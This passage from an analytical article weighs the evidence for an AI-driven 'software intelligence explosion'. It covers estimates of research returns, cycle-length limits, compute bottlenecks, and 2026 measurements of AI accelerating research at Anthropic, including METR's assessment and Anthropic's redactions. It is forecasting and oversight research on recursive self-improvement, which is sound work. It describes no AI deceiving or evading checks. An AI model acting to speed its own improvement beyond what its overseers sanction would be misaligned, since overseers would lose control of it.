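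Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho reanalysed these figures in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) and got a similar r of about 0.25. But they found little evidence in the data that research affects productivity. Research and productivity rose together so steadily that 66 year-to-year observations contain about as much information as three independent ones for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. A statistical test couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. The low value of r therefore depends on the assumption that this measure of research drives productivity. Productivity across an economy is also a poor guide to AI software, because it depends on much besides research.

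Erdil and colleagues then estimated r for five kinds of software. In the table below, SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Linear programming finds the best way to divide limited resources. Reinforcement learning trains AI by trial and error.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty | Evidence on efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 255 measurements of one chess program |
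| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | one average rate, 2012–2022 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | one average rate, 2015–2019 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | one average rate, 1997–2018 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | one average rate, 1998–2018 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Chess has by far the best data and is the only field with a central estimate below 1, though the estimate isn't significantly different from 1. Erdil and colleagues compared efficiency gains in the chess program Stockfish with the number of test games that volunteers' computers ran each day. They warn that the direction of cause and effect is uncertain, since people may run more tests when the program seems ready to improve.

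Chess also shows how much the estimate of r depends on the method. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the amount of testing by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. That is nearly three times the full model's estimate, and it puts r above the threshold instead of below it. Dividing the rates is accurate only once both have become steady, and they hadn't.

For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for progress and measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. With so little data, they couldn't check whether the model fitted. The evidence is weakest for SAT solvers, the only field whose whole range is above 1. Erdil and colleagues calculated progress in that field by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with another paper's finding that better algorithms had contributed at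 least as much as better hardware.

Forethought relies mainly on the computer vision estimate because it considers vision closer to the most advanced AI than the other four fields. It reports that an unpublished preliminary analysis by the research group Epoch suggests r is at least as high for large language models. Davidson and Tom Houlden's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, draws heavily on the same Epoch work, so its agreement isn't independent evidence.

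The vision estimate may be too low because it covers only efficiency, and Forethought argues that new abilities have mattered more. Including them would raise r. But the estimate may be too high because it measures research effort by counting authors, which leaves out other contributions to progress, such as the computing power used for experiments. If the true research effort grew twice as fast as the number of authors, r would fall from 1.4 to roughly 0.7. The estimate also covers how efficiently a model can be trained, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently a trained model can be used.

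If we accept the model and its data, the probability that r is above 1 for computer vision is more than three-quarters. That favours acceleration, but the range for r is too wide to predict what the acceleration would look like. Suppose λ is 1, so that twice as many researchers do twice as much. If r is 0.8, the elasticity is 0.75, and A rises about ninefold in three years under the equation above. If r is 2.4, the elasticity is nearly 1.6, and A becomes infinite in less than 21 months.

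### Why the length of a cycle matters

The equation dA/dt = A × log(A) can produce the growth that Ord places between exponential and singular, but dA/dt = A^e can't. Starting from 2, A reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three under the first equation. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's output rose slowly as the community grew, because they learned from one another.

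Few equations of this type give growth between exponential and singular. Ord's more important result is that such growth becomes the normal case once the model includes the time that improvements take. In the equations so far, each improvement speeds up research immediately. But a company has to design, train and test a better AI system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

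If the generation time has a minimum, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A can't become infinite by then, however large the gains are. Singular growth requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period. The gains from those cycles must also add up to infinity, but they needn't grow from one cycle to the next.

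If cycles of self-improvement shorten too slowly, growth can't be singular, however much A gains per cycle. For example, if the cycles last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, so A is still finite at any given time even if each cycle multiplies it by 2^A. But if the nth cycle lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, all the cycles together take about a century. A then becomes infinite by the end of that time, even if the cycles add just 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Singular growth therefore needn't be fast.

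Suppose a cycle takes at least one month, and improvements on the earlier path with e = 1.5 take effect only at the end of each month. A then rises each month by a twelfth of A^1.5.

| Time | Improvements take effect at once | Improvements take effect monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 | 3.5 |
| 18 months | 16 | 9.9 |
| 24 months | infinite | 67 |
| 30 months | – | about 38,000 |

In the monthly version, A is still finite on the date when the original equation gives infinity. It keeps accelerating after that because each cycle's gain is a larger percentage of A than the last.

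Ord finds it plausible that each cycle would instead raise A by the same percentage. Suppose every cycle raises A by 10%, and the first takes six months. If each cycle were 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many would fit into five years, and A would grow without limit in that time. But if no cycle can take less than a month, the cycles stop getting shorter after about fifty months, when A is about 5. From then on, A grows exponentially, roughly tripling each year, and reaches about 13 at five years. Growth would slow further once the software approached whatever limits it has.

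Each cycle of self-improvement very likely has a minimum length. In Ord's examples, a cycle takes decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, months for better ways of training a model, and seconds for better instructions and tools around an existing model. The fastest cycles improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of gains quickly if nothing else changed. Forethought argues that more efficient training could shorten the cycle for a while, but Ord expects training time to reach a limit eventually.

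In Burtsev's model, if each gain leads to 1.5 times as much gain in the next cycle, spending more on research can't make the gains multiply by more than 1.5 per cycle. Over a year, the gains could slightly more than double with a six-month cycle, or grow about 130-fold with a one-month cycle. Companies can speed up this growth only by shortening the cycle or strengthening the feedback.

These results are good reasons to doubt forecasts of infinite growth on a particular date, but they don't rule out an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. In the monthly table, A rises more than 500-fold in the six months after the supposed date of infinite growth. Ord warns that progress could be dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the curve, for instance if AI made research ten times faster.

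Ord's analysis also implies that an explosion would be harder to recognise in advance. If an AI system improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach infinity if the pattern continued. More generally, measuring the elasticity over a limited period can't show whether growth will be singular, because that depends on what happens at higher levels of A. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He suggests that governments might also require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

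## Whether computing power, people or data would limit self-improvement

AI companies find out whether an idea works mainly by running experiments, such as training one small model with the idea and another without it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, while the final training of its released models took 10%. If better software supplied a million extra AI researchers but no extra chips, most of them might have to wait to test their ideas. Each advance would also need more experiments than the last, because ideas get harder to find.

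Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's case for an explosion driven by software, considers this the best objection to that case. He tries to answer the objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025).

### How well researchers can replace computing power

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

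A standard formula shows what this means for research. Y is the amount of useful research, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and the two inputs have equal weight:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(KL). The table shows how much Y rises if both inputs start at 1 and only L increases.

| σ | Twice the labour | A thousand times | A million times | Ceiling |
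|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 266 | 250,000 | none |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is below 1, adding researchers without more computing power can speed up progress only to a limit. Epoch's argument against a software-driven explosion uses an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson calculates that a similar value in AI research would limit progress to about six times today's speed.

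A ceiling also changes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. As the number of researchers grows, each further 1% increase speeds up research by less, so the feedback from better software to faster research fades.

### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the research compute each company used per employee varied with the price of renting chips relative to average pay.

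The first version of the model treats compute itself as the input and gives a σ of 2.58. This means that each time the price of compute halved relative to wages, companies used about six times as much of it per employee. On this estimate, a very large number of AI researchers could mostly make up for a shortage of chips.

The alternative version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. If a company has ten times as much research compute but its largest model also needs ten times as much compute to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

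The same spending supports opposite conclusions depending on whether the input is measured as compute or as frontier-scale experiments, because their prices moved in opposite directions relative to pay. Compute became much cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it were a cheap substitute for staff. But the largest training runs grew so fast that the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than pay. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

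Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

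They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 and 2.58 is above it. With equal weights, a value of 0.89 would imply a ceiling of more than 300 times the starting rate. The estimate from 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out values below 1.

The data on research compute are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that puts experiments at nine times final training, although it may be based on a different division between research and training. The level of the ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Under the assumption of a constant ratio, the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes in the data, so Whitfill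 and Wu's second estimate can't show what companies did when such experiments became scarcer.

There is still a good reason to take the second version seriously. Accounting for the size of training runs changed the estimate enormously, which shouldn't have happened if compute alone were the right measure. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work in the largest models.

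### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson doubts that progress in algorithms depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs. He argues that over the past ten years these runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer experiments at that scale than before. If such experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he doesn't think it has. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck objection for the world as a whole, but a leading company might have kept up its own number of large experiments by buying a growing share of the world's chips.

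The direct evidence on small experiments is less favourable. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that, in research by a University of Chicago team, the improvements that helped most at large scale took the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Researchers limited to small experiments could miss much of that progress. However, companies may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for different methods.

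AI could also choose better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. That suggests AI can help choose experiments, but it doesn't show how many experiments better choices would save. Davidson also cites a small survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. If they are right, better researchers can get far more from a fixed stock of chips than a σ of 0.5 would allow, although the formula measures the effect of more researchers rather than better ones.

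More efficient code would let each experiment use less computing power. AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by just 1%. Forethought points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. But the largest training runs also become more efficient, so a company that uses the gain to train a better model will need better models in its experiments too. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the number of frontier-scale experiments therefore doesn't change.

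One reply to Davidson's post points out that compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour has grown by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour would now be so scarce relative to compute that more chips would be almost useless, yet companies keep buying them. This is a strong argument against a low σ for compute in general, but a much weaker one for frontier-scale experiments, which haven't multiplied in the same way.

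Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1, where compute would matter little early in an explosion and a lot later. A tenfold increase in researchers fits the early stage, since it would make research 2.8 times as productive if σ is 0.83 and 3.2 times if σ is 1. But a thousandfold increase would make research 10 times as productive if σ is 0.83 and 32 times if σ is 1, so the limit could matter sooner than he suggests. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software gains in less than a year would have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

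### The case for direct experiments

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data. To estimate returns to research, researchers have to guess how much effort went into each advance. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from computer vision, and counting staff at AI companies leaves out academic research.

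Even a moderate need for compute could change the answer. Ho and Whitfill have central estimates of r above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but they estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. If σ is 1, a 1% rise in the number of researchers then increases research effort by about a third of a per cent. That cuts each estimate of r to about a third and puts them all below 1.

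Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher improves an algorithm. Other experiments could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, or separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. Ho and Whitfill admit that tests at the largest scale would need as much compute as training a leading model, so few organisations could run them.

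We would also learn little from small changes in staffing. In the earlier table, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 46% when σ is 2 and by 33% when it is 0.5. An experiment would have to be very precise to detect this difference, even though it becomes enormous after a thousandfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human labour because it is cheaper. A company could also vary the amount of AI labour far more widely.

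### Tasks that still need people

Human researchers could be the scarce input if AI can do only some of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) models this by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

The Jones model doesn't make this distinction, so a large enough number of weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

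In his model, neither kind of progress is enough by itself. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is the tenfold one described earlier if no task can make up for another, and about 370-fold at Tadepalli's central estimate of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks, so total research can't exceed what the existing people and machines could do together, and it slows down as ideas get harder to find.

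An explosion therefore needs two returns to be above 1, because the lower one determines whether progress speeds up in the long run. The efficiency return is r, applied to how efficiently trained AI systems run. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return at 1.07, because efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research labour about 2.4-fold. For capability, he uses the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of its growth to better software and estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that still needed people. These figures give a capability return of 3.45.

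These figures are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of values. His condition for an explosion, that both returns are above 1, held in 49% of them. Only the capability return was above 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

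Knowing how fast efficiency grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli combined four estimates of annual efficiency growth, which ranged from about 9% to more than a threefold increase. The lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, so the dispute about small experiments applies here too.

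The capability estimate looks safer but also depends on a long extrapolation. Tadepalli estimates the share of research made up of long tasks from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, but some research projects take months. The capability return would still be about 1.4 under his lowest estimate of how quickly longer tasks become rare, if nothing else changed.

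A more serious problem is that the model leaves out the compute used for experiments, so it doesn't address the objection that chips would be the bottleneck. If experimental compute counts as part of research effort, Tadepalli's figures imply that effort has grown about threefold a year, and the efficiency return falls to 0.8. On the other hand, his model could be too pessimistic, because it never reaches full automation and counts superhuman judgement about what to research only as greater efficiency.

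### When better models need better data

Data could limit self-improvement even if AI did all the research. Some apparent progress in algorithms is progress in choosing and producing training data, and AI can't always produce more data just by thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's view that most algorithmic progress is of this kind, and the opposite view that most of it lets companies get more from the data they already have. If Millidge is right, the historical estimates of r may be a poor guide to what AI could achieve in research without new data.

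The kind of data also matters. Filtering bad text out of a training set probably helps only once. Companies can more easily increase the supply of tasks for later training, and AI could help create them. These tasks are easier to make when a computer can check the answer, as in programming. A shortage of data might therefore hold back broad capabilities, such as managing a team or negotiating a contract, while still allowing an explosion in narrow ones.

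### Limits that prevent an explosion and limits that end one

A limit prevents an explosion only if it is strong enough at the start. The next table combines the equal-weights formula with the Jones model. It assumes that AI does all the research, that the number of AI researchers grows in line with software efficiency, and that compute for experiments stays fixed. Progress speeds up when r times the percentage gain in research from 1% more researchers is above 1.

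| σ | r = 1.4 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never speeds up | Speeds up until the workforce has doubled |
| 0.83 | Never speeds up | Speeds up until the workforce has grown 32-fold |
| 1 | Never speeds up | Keeps speeding up |
| 2 | Slows at first, then speeds up once the workforce has grown about sixfold | Keeps speeding up |

An r of 1.4 is the previous section's central estimate for computer vision, and 3 is near the top of most published ranges. With an r of 1.4, a need for compute can prevent self-sustaining acceleration even when there is no ceiling on research. With an r of 3 and a σ of 0.83, acceleration begins but ends after about as much software progress as two and a half years would bring at Forethought's estimate of the recent pace. If more efficient software produced proportionately more useful experiments as well as more researchers, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration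 would no longer depend on compute, and any r above 1 would be enough.

Other limits would probably take effect later. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient after AI automates AI research. That equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace, so reaching even the lowest limit within months would still be an explosion. Limited training compute might end it sooner. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI in full proportion until they need larger training runs than the company can afford, and then stop helping.

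Computing power wouldn't stay fixed for long either, since better AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on chips. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, or about 80% in six months. An 80% increase would do little for a company whose AI workforce had grown a thousandfold in the same time, but several years of such growth could revive progress that had stalled for lack of experiments.

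## What has been measured inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research AI was doing. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure could be too high if they tend to exaggerate Claude's role. In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the research tasks on Anthropic's chart but completed none of them autonomously.

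These shares don't measure how much faster the research is going. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without finishing any of it sooner, and it could also speed up work that people lead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation relies on a short run of data.

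OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work. OpenAI's data on how its models do without help are much less impressive. According to Naam, the models succeeded unaided on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes, and July's figure was similar to the average for the whole period.

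By contrast, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. Extrapolating from other benchmarks, Naam estimates about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the figure from OpenAI's own research. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest.

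That is good evidence that the models can't yet do research by themselves. It is weaker evidence about whether they are improving, because researchers probably give harder tasks to better models, which would keep the success rate flat. A model that needs correcting every 15 minutes might still save its user a lot of time.

Anthropic also estimated the overall speed-up in its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models. According to thezvi, the estimate was at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September. It was 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5.

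### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders had little way to check such claims until 5 November, when METR published a much closer examination, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staffing and the use of AI agents. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

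METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, their scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The pseudonymous forum user dprkay, who redrew METR's graph, puts the new trend at 29 points a year (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), which implies an earlier trend of about 15. Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that a five-point rise on Epoch's index corresponds to a doubling in the length of tasks that AI can complete. If a point on Anthropic's index is worth the same, that length used to double every four months and now doubles about every two.

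METR estimates that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The team had some disagreements, but most of the staff on the project accepted the estimate. Thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

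### How much the estimate depends on the method

METR's result varies a good deal with the choice of models and method:

| Estimate | Recent growth relative to earlier growth |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, which adds newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |

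All of these figures are above 1, so some acceleration is likely, but the lowest shows almost none. METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic may have understated the scores of its earlier models, in which case part of the doubling isn't real. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone is more reliable.

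Anthropic's unreleased models help to distinguish faster progress from a single jump. Its public models are consistent with Claude Mythos being a large step forward, after which progress continued at the old pace. A larger model might produce such a step once without permanently speeding up research. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and thezvi argues that their scores rule out a jump followed by the old pace.

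Dprkay found that the data also fit a mixture, with a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The analysis is informal and covers only a few models, with graphs that dprkay had Claude make, but this explanation is plausible. If it is right, part of the past year's gain was a one-off improvement, though the remaining acceleration is still large.

The index mainly measures performance on well-specified tasks. The journalists Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that a program or a language model can grade these tasks, unlike "messy" ones that are harder to define. Fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes is well specified, while deciding which research project to fund is messy. Companies can train models most easily on work that a computer can grade, so the index may have accelerated more than the models'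 usefulness. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearly saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right.

METR gives two other reasons it could be overestimating the acceleration. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any return to normal look like a speed-up, and causes other than AI may have mattered more than METR thinks. But METR could also be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen further recently and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

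### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. AI would then be making its progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

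The 80% is a judgement, because measuring it would require comparing the company with a similar one that didn't use AI, and no such company exists. METR relied instead on interviews, surveys and internal data, which it says are consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress.

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

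Twelvefold productivity and a doubled rate of progress could still both be true. Suppose people account for a third of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill's estimate implies, and the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 1. If all the researchers become 12 times as productive, total research rises by a factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. A company's research could therefore speed up much less than its staff's productivity rises, though this doesn't make the polls any more reliable.

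Data on computer code show a similar pattern. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies AI coding agents have more than doubled researchers' total output. For example, if research is the product of coding and other work, with equal weights, then eight times as much code and the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. This may overstate AI's effect, since the same job can often be done in fewer lines. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

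METR found that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so Anthropic still needs its human researchers, whose time could become the bottleneck. Researchers at the company did describe "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon make such contributions.

METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is some evidence against the objection that a shortage of chips would quickly cancel out the benefit of using AIs as researchers. However, METR changed its mind several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its present view. Anthropic's supply of chips may also have grown during the year, so the company hasn't tested what would happen if its AI workforce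 grew enormously and its chip supply didn't.

### What Anthropic kept secret

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions but not its estimates of algorithmic progress, its detailed findings on bottlenecks or the forecasts it had seen. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

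Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety work. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. Other researchers can't properly check the estimate, though none of this shows that it is wrong.

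Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the day METR published the report. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, though it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

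Differences between two versions of an earlier Anthropic report are a reason to want outside checks. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a fuller, private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

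The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Anthropic's own evidence was compatible with no gap at all, but "not yet by a factor of 2" suggests a clear one. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

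In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that from her reading, Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

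METR (2026) had already objected to Anthropic's evidence in May, when it found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and lack of detail, and argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. The November assessment suggests this worry was sensible, since METR now thinks progress has doubled while AI is still mostly an assistant.

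### Why a doubled rate isn't yet self-sustaining

Even if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, and AI is the main cause, the rate could then hold steady, fall again or keep rising. Comparing one year with the years before it can't show which will happen.

A self-sustaining acceleration would continue even if training compute and staff stopped growing. Both have been growing, which makes it harder to tell whether the acceleration is self-sustaining. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute that grows at a steady rate still contributes to progress every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

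Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong AI's contribution would need to be for that. They used the Epoch index to put numbers into their model of AI's feedback loops, and calculated that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The requirement is high because ideas get harder to find, so research has to become more productive just to keep the same pace. Over ten points, 15% a point compounds to about a fourfold increase in productivity.

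Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate the real gain in productivity, which they put at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Compounded over ten points, that would make research only about 2.4 times as productive.

The next table shows what would happen to a company that was gaining 29 index points a year and then stopped adding chips and staff. It assumes that doubling research effort doubles progress, that improvements take effect immediately and that the two indexes use the same scale. The 20% row is an example of a gain above the threshold.

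| Gain in research productivity per index point | Pace at the start | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 29 points a year | 21 | 16 |
| 15% | 29 points a year | 29 | 29 |
| 20% | 29 points a year | 42 | 76 |

The company starts each row with the same doubled rate, so the rate alone doesn't distinguish a temporary acceleration from an explosion. The difference depends on how quickly AI's usefulness to research rises as the models improve, which the size of the productivity gain alone doesn't show. For example, if staff went from 6 times as productive to 12 times while the models gained ten points, the increase would be only about 7% a point.

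Like Cunningham and colleagues, Naam thinks AI's self-improvement loop is too weak at present to sustain itself, but he thinks it has further to go. He argues that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger, whereas their figures, a gain of 9% where 15% is necessary, imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

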